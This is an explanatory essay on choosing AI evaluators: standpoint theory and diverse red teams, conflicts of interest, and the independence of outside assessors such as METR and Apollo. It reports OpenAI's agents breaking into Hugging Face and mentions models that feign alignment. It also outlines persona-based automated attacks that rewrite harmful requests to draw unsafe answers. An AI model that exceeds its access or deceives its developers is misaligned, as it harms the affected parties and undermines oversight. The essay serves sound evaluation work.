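Standpoint theory is a family of views in the philosophy of knowledge which hold that people with little power can come to know some things better than people with more. It bears on whose judgement should count for more when careful raters disagree. Researchers who want marginalized groups to take part in AI evaluation often appeal to it, sometimes in a cruder form than its proponents would accept.

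### Factory work, housework and the "outsider within"

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels held that factory workers were in a better position than factory owners to know that the owners exploited them. As Tilton and Toole recount in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, feminist scholars objected that this analysis overlooked childbirth, cleaning and care, which make all other work possible.

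In 1974 the sociologist Dorothy Smith argued that her discipline took its concepts from the world of managers and professionals. These people, mostly men, could devote themselves to abstract work because women cooked their meals and raised their children. A woman who became a sociologist knew both worlds, so she could notice what the discipline's concepts left out.

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock based a fuller theory on women's work in *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 2020), an essay first published in 1983. Society punishes women who do not conform to their role, which gives them evidence that people enforce the role and that it is not simply natural. Men benefit from the arrangement and can more easily accept it as natural. Hartsock added that women's work lets one begin constructing a feminist standpoint but not complete it.

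In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, wrote about Black women who worked as servants in white homes. They saw how white families lived but never belonged to those families. Collins thought that Black women in sociology were outsiders within too, because what they knew from their own lives clashed with what their colleagues treated as normal.

The philosopher Sandra Harding drew a research method from these arguments. She advised researchers to start from the lives of marginalized people to reach conclusions that are "less partial and distorted". In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she called her standard strong objectivity, which also requires researchers to examine their own assumptions. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, was warier of claims that some standpoints are privileged. She argued in *Situated Knowledges* (1988)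 that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and that the views of marginalized people are also partial and need as much critical examination as any others.

### Three theses

These writers disagreed about much, including whether they shared a theory. But most versions of standpoint theory combine three theses, which differ greatly in strength.

Few philosophers would deny the situated knowledge thesis, which is that people's social position affects what they experience and what concepts they have for describing it, and therefore what they are likely to know.

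The advantage thesis is more contentious. It holds that, on some questions, people in some marginalized positions are better placed to know the answer than people in privileged ones. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, illustrates it with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a crime novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers assume she is stupid and talk freely in front of her. She also empties their rubbish, compares notes with other servants, and has long experience of predicting how employers will behave, because her living depends on it. As a result, she solves the murder before the authorities do.

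Blanche is an illustration rather than evidence, because a novelist can make any character right. She has the kind of advantage Wylie has in mind, with more evidence, better ways to check it, and less reason to protect the family's version of events. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists similar reasons why oppressed people might understand oppression better: more informative experiences of it, stronger incentives to learn about it, and contact with others who know about it.

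According to the achievement thesis, a standpoint is a critical understanding that people work out together by examining and resisting the conditions they live under. Being a woman does not give anyone a feminist standpoint, and a man can acquire one by doing this work alongside women.

Wylie argues that position can make a difference even without a standpoint. At the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, nearly half of the attendees said they had no affiliation with feminism. Yet the researchers in this new field, most of them women, challenged sexist assumptions in almost every active area of archaeology. Wylie argues that this happened because they belonged to the first generations of archaeologists in which women made up more than a fifth, and their presence unsettled ideas about gender that their colleagues had taken for granted.

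### The argument in steps

The case for diverse evaluators can be reconstructed in eight steps, each of which depends on different theses.

1. A red team finds a failure only if somebody on it thinks to look for it and recognizes it. (This needs none of the theses.)
2. What people look for and recognize depends partly on their social position. (Situated knowledge.)
3. Evaluators who share a position therefore tend to miss the same failures, and an equally able team from several positions would miss fewer. (From 1 and 2.)
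4. Members of a marginalized group are often better placed than others to recognize failures that harm the group. (Advantage.)
5. Commissioners draw most of their evaluators from more privileged positions. (This is a factual claim and needs none of the theses.)
6. Adding members of marginalized groups would therefore reveal failures that red teams now miss. (From 1, 4 and 5.)
7. People who have achieved a standpoint recognize such failures better than other members of the group. (Achievement.)
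8. Commissioners should therefore look for people with a relevant standpoint and not settle for a demographic match. (From 6 and 7.)

The general case for a mixed team requires only the first three steps and the weakest thesis. Like the coverage model, it fails if the added evaluators are much weaker testers. It also assumes that social position affects how people search, an effect Hong and Page did not model.

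A commissioner's reason to recruit one group rather than another comes from step 4, and the evidence for that step is mixed. In Google DeepMind's exercise, in-group raters flagged more hate speech, though not necessarily more accurately, and in-group attackers had no clear advantage. DeepMind recruited people by group membership, so its results provide little evidence about step 7. The argument also applies only to harms that a group has learned about through its position, so it gives no reason to expect marginalized people to be better than anyone else at judging instructions for a nerve agent.

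### Criticism without a privileged position

The philosopher Helen Longino reached a similar conclusion about diversity without step 4. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. A rise in reported side effects, for example, suggests that a drug has become more dangerous only if doctors report side effects as often as before. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so a community needs members who do not share it and can criticize it. Longino set out four norms for such a community, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

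- It has recognized venues where people can publish or voice criticism.
- Its members take up criticism, so that their beliefs change over time in response.
- It has public standards that critics and defenders can both appeal to.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, tempered by differences in expertise, so no view prevails because its holders have more power.

By these norms, a long list of varied testers proves little. A company that invites criticism of its chatbot but decides in private which criticisms count has provided a venue for criticism, but perhaps nothing else the norms require.

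Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, treats the two arguments as rival theories of how including minorities improves science, one holding that the mixture of people helps and the other that particular people know more. Kristen Intemann's *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (2010) compares standpoint theory with feminist empiricism, Longino's tradition. Intemann finds that the two have grown much closer but still differ on which kind of diversity helps and what part ethical and political values may play. She proposes merging them, with standpoint theory supplying what feminist empiricism lacks.

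The disagreement would affect who joins a red team. Suppose the pharmacy company wants to know whether its chatbot should ever tell a user how many sleeping tablets are dangerous. A commissioner who followed Longino would want people with conflicting assumptions: the paramedic who would never give the number, the carer who needs it, and somebody who thinks chatbots refuse far too often. These evaluators would have to answer one another's criticisms, and the company would have to answer them all.

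A commissioner who followed standpoint theory would start with people who have lived through a suicidal crisis, especially those who have campaigned together for better treatment. These people would help decide what to test, and their judgement of the replies would carry extra weight. The critic of refusals would have no special claim to a place.

The two commissioners would also disagree about DeepMind's practice of normally choosing both raters from the targeted group. Standpoint theory offers some support for the practice, but on Longino's view it is risky because two members of a group may share an assumption that neither notices. Longino's norms count against leaving a group out because it lacks power, but once its members have a fair hearing, they must persuade the others like anyone else.

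### A group that learns more because others ignore it

The advantage thesis needs an explanation of how a disadvantage could lead to better knowledge. In *Those Who Know Better*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2023) offers one that starts from the observation that powerful groups often ignore what marginalized people tell them, while marginalized people cannot safely ignore the powerful. Her explanation does not involve women's work or the experience of oppression.

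In her computer simulations, a group of agents tries to learn which of two options is better. The agents know that option A works half the time, but they don't know whether option B works slightly more or slightly less often. In fact, B works slightly more often. For attackers on a red team, A could be an established attack and B a new one.

Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, agents whose belief is above 0.5 test B and the rest test A. They share the results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They learn nothing new from testing A. If every agent's belief falls to 0.5 or below, nobody tests B again, so the mistake becomes permanent.

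Wu divides the agents into two groups that differ only in whose results they learn from. Marginalized agents learn from everyone's results, but dominant agents ignore results from the marginalized group.

A small example shows why this can help the people who are ignored. Suppose B works 60% of the time, and six agents each start with a belief of 0.7 and test B once. An agent gives up on B after seeing at least three more failures than successes, which lowers its belief to about 0.41 or below. If all six share their results, there is a 4.1% chance that they see at most one success and all give up.

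Now suppose that four of the six are dominant and ignore the other two. The two marginalized agents still have a 4.1% chance of giving up after the first round. But in 60% of those cases the dominant agents, who have seen only their own four results, keep testing B. The marginalized agents see the new results and may change their minds.

Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. The marginalized group learned the truth more often than the dominant group in every combination, and it also learned faster. Part of this advantage follows from the simulation's rules. Because marginalized agents see all the dominant group's evidence, the dominant group cannot stay right while the marginalized group stays wrong, but the reverse can happen.

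More surprisingly, the marginalized group also learned the truth more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, except on very easy problems. The community as a whole did worse than one with full sharing because the dominant group had less evidence.

Wu also tried giving agents more contacts within their own group than outside it. Marginalized agents still learned the truth more often, even when they had fewer contacts than dominant agents, although they lost their advantage in speed. In another version, dominant agents discounted the marginalized group's evidence but did not ignore it. Both groups then always ended with the same belief, but the marginalized group reached the truth sooner.

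The model shows that such an advantage is possible but not how common it is. It has only two groups, and everyone in it faces the same problem, whereas a chatbot may treat two groups of users quite differently. It also depends on marginalized agents seeing the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, who introduced this kind of model to the philosophy of science, notes in a commentary in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that the model does not apply to a group shut out of education and therefore unable to see that evidence.

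This condition matters in red-teaming, where companies keep many of their findings confidential. Wu points out that the same model describes industrial scientists who read academic research but withhold their own. A developer that studies public reports of its chatbot's failures while hiding its internal tests would be in the favoured position, and the affected communities would be in the dominant group's.

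Under the model, a commissioner also has more reason to listen to marginalized evaluators than to defer to them, because the agents differ only in whose evidence they use. If everyone shared all their evidence, both groups would have the same evidence and the marginalized group would lose its advantage.

### Essentialism and automatic privilege

Critics have long accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some defining nature. They argue that if women as a group know something that men do not, then all women and only women must have something in common.

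Wylie replies that the theory concerns social arrangements, such as who does which work for whom, and that these arrangements vary and can change. She concedes that Hartsock's early essay was vulnerable on one point, its use of psychoanalysis to explain how childhood shapes women's outlook. Harding criticized that approach in 1986, noting that the traits it assigned to women closely resembled those other writers assigned to Africans, including men.

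An appeal to shared experience has a similar problem, because women's experiences vary with race, class and much else. Collins raised this objection to theories built around white women, but Tilton and Toole observe that it also applies to her own account of Black women, who differ in sexuality, disability and class. The achievement thesis offers a solution. If people reach a standpoint by comparing their different experiences and finding what explains them, they need not have had the same experience.

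That thesis also answers the objection that the theory makes oppressed people automatically right. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist has held that view. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, notes that the view could not explain why some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideas that justify their treatment. Oppression can also deprive people of education and information. In one of Wylie's examples, a worker in a Mexican export factory may know exactly how managers squeeze more work out of people but not why the company moved production there from West Virginia.

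These replies save the theory from implausible claims, but they leave open what being marginalized contributes if anyone can achieve a standpoint. Some theorists answer that being marginalized is necessary but not sufficient for a standpoint. Tilton and Toole say it is neither. In their view, marginalized people are more likely to notice oppression because it happens to them, and a standpoint is built around what they notice.

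The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because if in-group raters do no better than others in an experiment, a defender can say that those raters had not achieved a standpoint. A fair test would have to identify people with a standpoint in advance, for example by their years of work in a patients' organisation, and compare them with other members of the group and with outsiders. It would also need an independent assessment of how serious each failure is.

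### Which group counts

Everyone belongs to many groups at once. If disadvantage brought knowledge, the most disadvantaged person in the world should know the most, which is hard to reconcile with the effects of being denied an education. Wylie answers that nobody can say in general which positions matter. Gender may be central to one question and irrelevant to another, and only investigation can show when it matters.

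This answer works well for a known risk. To test replies about rapid weight loss, the pharmacy company should recruit people who have had eating disorders, whatever their ethnicity or income. But a red team is also supposed to find risks that nobody has thought of, and a commissioner cannot match evaluators to those. The commissioner then has to choose a group by guessing what harms might occur, and diverse evaluators were meant partly to correct such guesses. Singapore's organisers reduced this problem by letting each country's specialists name the prejudices to test, but the organisers still had to choose the countries and the specialists.

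### Deferring to whoever is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic ideas of standpoint theory but objects to how people often apply them. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he recalls a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. She had in mind people who grew up in poor, segregated neighbourhoods, and he was not one of them. His parents had entered the United States under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages had helped him reach advanced classes, university and a professorship. The background that set him apart from people who grew up in those neighbourhoods also made him likely to be asked to speak for them.

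Táíwò calls the general problem elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members gain control of the attention and resources meant for the whole group. A company that asks its only Nigerian engineer whether a chatbot would offend Nigerians risks the same problem. The degree, English and visa that helped her get the job also set her apart from most people in Nigeria. If the company defers to her, it may report that it consulted the affected group even though it heard from almost none of its members.

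He proposes building new rooms instead, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In 2014, within a month of the city's switch to river water, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty scientists, insisted the water was safe and later left two contaminated samples out of a report. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the report was fraudulent.

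The residents had noticed a failure that the official evaluators denied, but they also needed equipment, expertise and a way to force a response.

Other philosophers defend deference. Tilton and Toole discuss a case from Pearlman and Williams in which a non-binary person says that toilet signs showing mermaids and aliens are harmful, even if well meant. Pearlman and Williams argue that listeners who are not non-binary should normally accept this judgement, even if they are given no reason, because the speaker knows more about such experiences.

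Tilton and Toole reply that a person who accepts the judgement without understanding it cannot explain it to anyone else or recognize a similar harm in another setting. They recommend giving the testimony special weight while asking about the reasons for it. This argument is strong in red-teaming because a developer told only that a reply is insulting can block that reply, but needs to know the reason in order to find similar replies.

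Their argument does not settle every case. If people targeted by an insult have the right to judge it, as Weidinger and colleagues hold, a developer may have reason to follow the targets' judgment even if outsiders understand the issue equally well. The developer would still face Táíwò's question of which members speak for the group.

### From philosophy to AI evaluation

Fazelpour and Fleisher combine these ideas to explain what goes wrong when AI developers discard disagreement. They call the problem perspectival homogenization, which occurs when a choice in designing or testing a system unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant differences of view. This can happen when a commissioner selects evaluators, when a majority vote settles their disagreements, or when a report gives only combined scores. They want developers to look for the problem at each stage, because a team that collects ratings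 may have no control over how others use them.

They endorse standpoint theory, including the achievement thesis. They therefore warn that if a commissioner adds raters from a marginalized group who have had no chance to develop the relevant understanding, the test may miss the same harms as before while everyone becomes more confident in it. They suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, where people with a standpoint are easier to find.

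This is more promising than recruiting by demographic category, but it raises Táíwò's problem again, since leaders and professional advocates are often a group's better-connected members. Asking an organisation how it consults its members would be a reasonable precaution.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also note that their case does not depend on standpoint theory. A weaker claim, that people in different positions have different evidence, supports much of it. This claim is roughly step 3 of the argument above, and it may be all a commissioner needs to justify a mixed team.

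Their advice on how evaluators should work together needs more qualification. They argue that the benefits of diversity come from interaction between evaluators, not from adding up isolated judgements. They imagine an evaluator who sees that someone could combine a chatbot's answer with other datasets to expose private information. If she works alone, her colleagues learn nothing from her, and a majority vote may discard her judgement as an outlier.

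This argument is persuasive for raters, but attackers can gain from diversity while searching separately, as in the coverage model. Wu's simulations also show that full sharing can lead everyone to abandon a good idea after a few unlucky results. A commissioner could have attackers search separately before comparing findings, and have raters exchange reasons as soon as each has recorded a first judgement.

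Those first judgements are worth keeping even after the raters agree. Fazelpour and Fleisher treat disagreement as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust a conclusion. If well-informed raters split over many of a chatbot's replies, a reader should have less confidence in its overall safety score. A verdict deserves more confidence when people with different backgrounds reach it for different reasons than when they all reason alike.

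## Employers, funders and convictions of evaluators

Evaluators from very different backgrounds may still work for the same company, depend on the same funder or hold the same beliefs about AI. Any of these can bias their verdicts in the same direction. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could sway an evaluator's judgement. It can sway even honest evaluators, often without their noticing.

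### Where a stake can act

Suppose the pharmacy company hires a small testing firm that would like a second contract. The firm's staff first choose what to ask the chatbot. They can easily justify asking about common painkillers because customers ask about those most, but those are also the questions the chatbot answers best.

The testers must then decide when to stop. If one line of questioning produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time, 50 attempts have a 64% chance of exposing it, and 200 attempts have a 98% chance. A tester who would be relieved to find nothing has less reason to continue past 50 attempts.

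Borderline cases leave more room for judgment. If the firm collects 20 plainly dangerous replies and 40 doubtful ones, a rater who counts a quarter of the doubtful ones as failures reports 30 failures, while one who counts three-quarters reports 50. The firm and the company also agree on what to publish, and they may put faults that the company has promised to fix in a private appendix.

These losses multiply. If the firm loses a fifth of the failures at each of the four points, its public report will contain only about 41% of what a disinterested team would have reported (0.8⁴), though each decision may look reasonable. A stake can also lead evaluators to exaggerate a problem. An attacker who is paid for each failure, or who wants recognition, has a reason to count every doubtful reply as a failure.

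### Experts working for the prosecution or the defence

The best experimental evidence that an employer can sway an honest expert comes from forensic psychology. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files on sex offenders and score how dangerous each man was. They randomly led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and each expert met briefly with a lawyer who appeared to represent their side.

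The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap between the two groups reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen expert from the other group 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference. The gaps were larger on a scale where experts judge traits such as lack of remorse than on one based mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

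The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the difference cannot be due to lawyers picking sympathetic experts. In real cases lawyers do pick sympathetic experts, which could widen the difference.

The result applies best to raters, who also score fixed material on a scale. Rating how harmful a chatbot's reply is resembles judging remorse more than counting convictions. But an expert witness knows that a lawyer wants to win, and a company that sincerely wants to find its chatbot's faults may not create the same pressure. The experiment is also weak evidence about attackers, who have to find the material before anyone can score it. A commissioner could reduce the risk by asking raters about observable facts, such as whether a reply recommends more than the maximum dose, and by not telling them who ordered the test.

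### Companies that fund tests of their own drugs

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies had favourable results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. They did no worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so careless methods do not explain the gap.

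Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Their review, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-funded comparisons. This casts doubt on the innocent explanation that companies mostly pay to test drugs that work. The reviewers pointed to choices that could produce this pattern, including the dose of the rival drug and which patients could take part.

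Publication can distort the record further. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the remaining 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered 51% of all 74 positive.

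Red-teamers have more freedom than drug researchers, who usually name their main outcome in advance, and no regulator holds a full file of red-team tests against which to check what developers publish. Similar distortions are therefore plausible in red-teaming, but the drug figures don't measure how large they are. The incentives also differ, because a failed trial is bad news for a drug's maker, while a developer can present a list of faults as proof that it looked for them and fixed them.

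### Who pays AI evaluators

The small organisations that test leading AI models for dangerous abilities are mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Not all take money from the developers, but they still need their cooperation. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company employees.

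Evaluators depend on developers to different degrees. In a comment on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, the nonprofit Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic pays for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The two companies were already partners in a plan to give about 30,000 Accenture staff training on Anthropic's model Claude, so that they could help other businesses adopt it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is too big to depend on one evaluation contract, but a damning report on Claude could hurt the business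 it is trying to build around the model. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Developers can also control how long evaluators have to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to evaluate the Astra model before its release and cut back its plans to fit, but it got four. According to the evaluators' voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A clean result after four days is weaker evidence than one after 20, even if SecureBio has no financial stake in the outcome.

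### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models through the same kind of connection that customers use. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for placing evaluators inside the developer instead, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. In the first trial of this approach, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

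METR and Redwood ran the second trial at OpenAI that summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

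The terms at OpenAI were narrower than many researchers had expected. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

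Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied to critics that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

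### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial independence, but as late as October 5 they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

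The companies have a real interest in confidentiality, because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival, but judging a risk may require the same facts. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

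The report on the Hugging Face attack is a rare record of how a developer can influence evaluators who are trying to be honest. METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also disclosed that a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. No one had to threaten them, because they knew what the other party hoped for, as the forensic psychologists did, though the psychologists did not disclose it.

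An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. However, readers had to take some of the evidence on trust because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

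Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He said managers told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking any intellectual property. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which she had once had access to for her work.

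OpenAI, by contrast, said in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told KJZZ, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is right, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

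### Shared convictions

An evaluator can have no financial stake and still want a particular answer. Borjas and Breznau (2024) studied this in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, using an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams were given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. After stating their views on immigration policy, the researchers estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

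Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive, or less negative, effects of immigration on support for welfare than teams that opposed it. The difference came largely from how the teams set up their analyses. Other participants scored the teams' methods and gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

Nobody can assign convictions at random, so teams with different views may also have differed in training or experience. An earlier analysis of the experiment, by Breznau and many of the participants, left more than 95% of the variation in results unexplained. A team's politics would therefore be a poor predictor of its answer, even if politics shifted the average. Still, the experiment resembles open-ended red-teaming more closely than the drug trials do, because the teams had to make many defensible choices without a fixed procedure.

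The worry in AI evaluation is that most evaluators hold similar views. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, describes evaluators and company staff who share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. As quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, it warns of an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. For example, if five organisations all think the main danger is a model deceiving its developers, they may all test for deception and overlook unfair treatment of job applicants.

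Kalkar and colleagues think that ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator can list her shares and sell them, but she may not know which of her beliefs affect her work, and she cannot dispose of them in the same way. A commissioner who asked about evaluators' beliefs might also use the answers to keep out critics.

One reply is that evaluators can have views and still be neutral. Kalkar and colleagues accept this, and ask only that evaluators' commitments not settle the findings in advance. Another is that shared concern about a risk can be a form of expertise. Someone who has worried for years about models that hide their intentions will know more ways to catch one than someone who finds the idea silly, and few people spend years learning to test for a danger they don't believe in. Anthropic asks its evaluators to understand how a test can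 go wrong if a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and most people who know this probably learned it because the problem worried them.

This defence works better for attackers than for raters. Suspicion makes an attacker search longer, and other people can check whatever she finds. But a suspicious rater may interpret an ambiguous reply as a plot, and a trusting one may dismiss a real warning, with no later step to correct either mistake. The defence also does not address CDT's point about the field as a whole. Expertise in one risk is a good reason to hire a particular evaluator, but not to hire only evaluators who fear that risk.

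### Pooled funding

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused to give its top rating, the bank could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law to prevent AI companies from shopping for lenient evaluators in the same way. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

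Evaluators would receive fees for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, with no bonus for finding more failures. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

Such a fund would remove much of the incentive to please a client, but evaluators would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, who control access to their models. METR, which takes no fees, is already in this position. The fund would therefore need to come with a legal right of access. Whoever ran it would also have convictions, and could fill the field with like-minded evaluators more thoroughly than any single company could.

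### Recusal

Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest stand aside. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative hold shares in it, and add that evaluators should not sell the company advice on fixing the problems they find. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Several of their co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from a larger role for auditors but would also have to follow the rules.

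Stricter rules that require everyone with a friend or former colleague at the company to withdraw might leave nobody able to do the work. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A commissioner could instead let people with such ties attack the system but not rate the results or write the conclusions. Recusal does little to address convictions, since every qualified evaluator has some.

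### Opposed teams

Commissioners can make use of evaluators' convictions by choosing teams that disagree. The pharmacy company might recruit one team that thinks chatbots give dangerous advice and another that thinks they refuse too many reasonable questions. The teams would agree beforehand on what to test and what counts as a failure, then rate the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts. If both call a reply dangerous, the company can be fairly sure that neither team's outlook produced the verdict. Where they disagree, readers can see which findings depend on the choice of evaluator.

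Teams with different convictions about AI risk may never agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. The participants identified questions that events could answer by 2030, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

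Opposed teams can also share a blind spot, such as ignorance of Spanish brand names. The midpoint between their verdicts may also be wrong. If one side has more money or better access, its case will look stronger than it is. A commissioner who uses opposed teams should therefore give them equal time and access, and publish both verdicts with their reasons.

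## AI models as attackers and raters

An AI model has no financial stake in the company it tests, and using one as an attacker can spare people from having to provoke insults about themselves. But people's choices still shape the composition of a red team made up of models. The commissioner chooses the models, writes their instructions and picks the examples they start from. Each model's developer has already chosen its training text and which answers to reward.

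An AI model can also have something like a conflict of interest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, applies the term to tests in which a model rates the safety of its own answers or those of a closely related model.

### Attackers with invented identities

Many automated attackers start with a list of harmful requests and rewrite them until one works. The program RainbowPlus varies each request by type of risk and style of attack. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added a persona, a description of an imaginary person.

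The PersonaTeaming method takes a request from a published collection. The commissioner can assign a persona or have a model generate one to suit the request. A model that generates a persona also scores how well the new persona and the current one fit the request, and keeps the better match. The model then rewrites the request as that person might put it, the system under test answers, and a rater model marks the answer safe or unsafe. The success rate is the share of rewritten requests that draw an unsafe answer. A variety score from 0 to 1 rises as the requests share fewer words.

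The researchers wrote two "expert" personas (a political strategist and a historical revisionist) and two ordinary-user personas (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). They first tested the attacks only on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 2,000 rewritten requests for each version of the method. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models from three companies.

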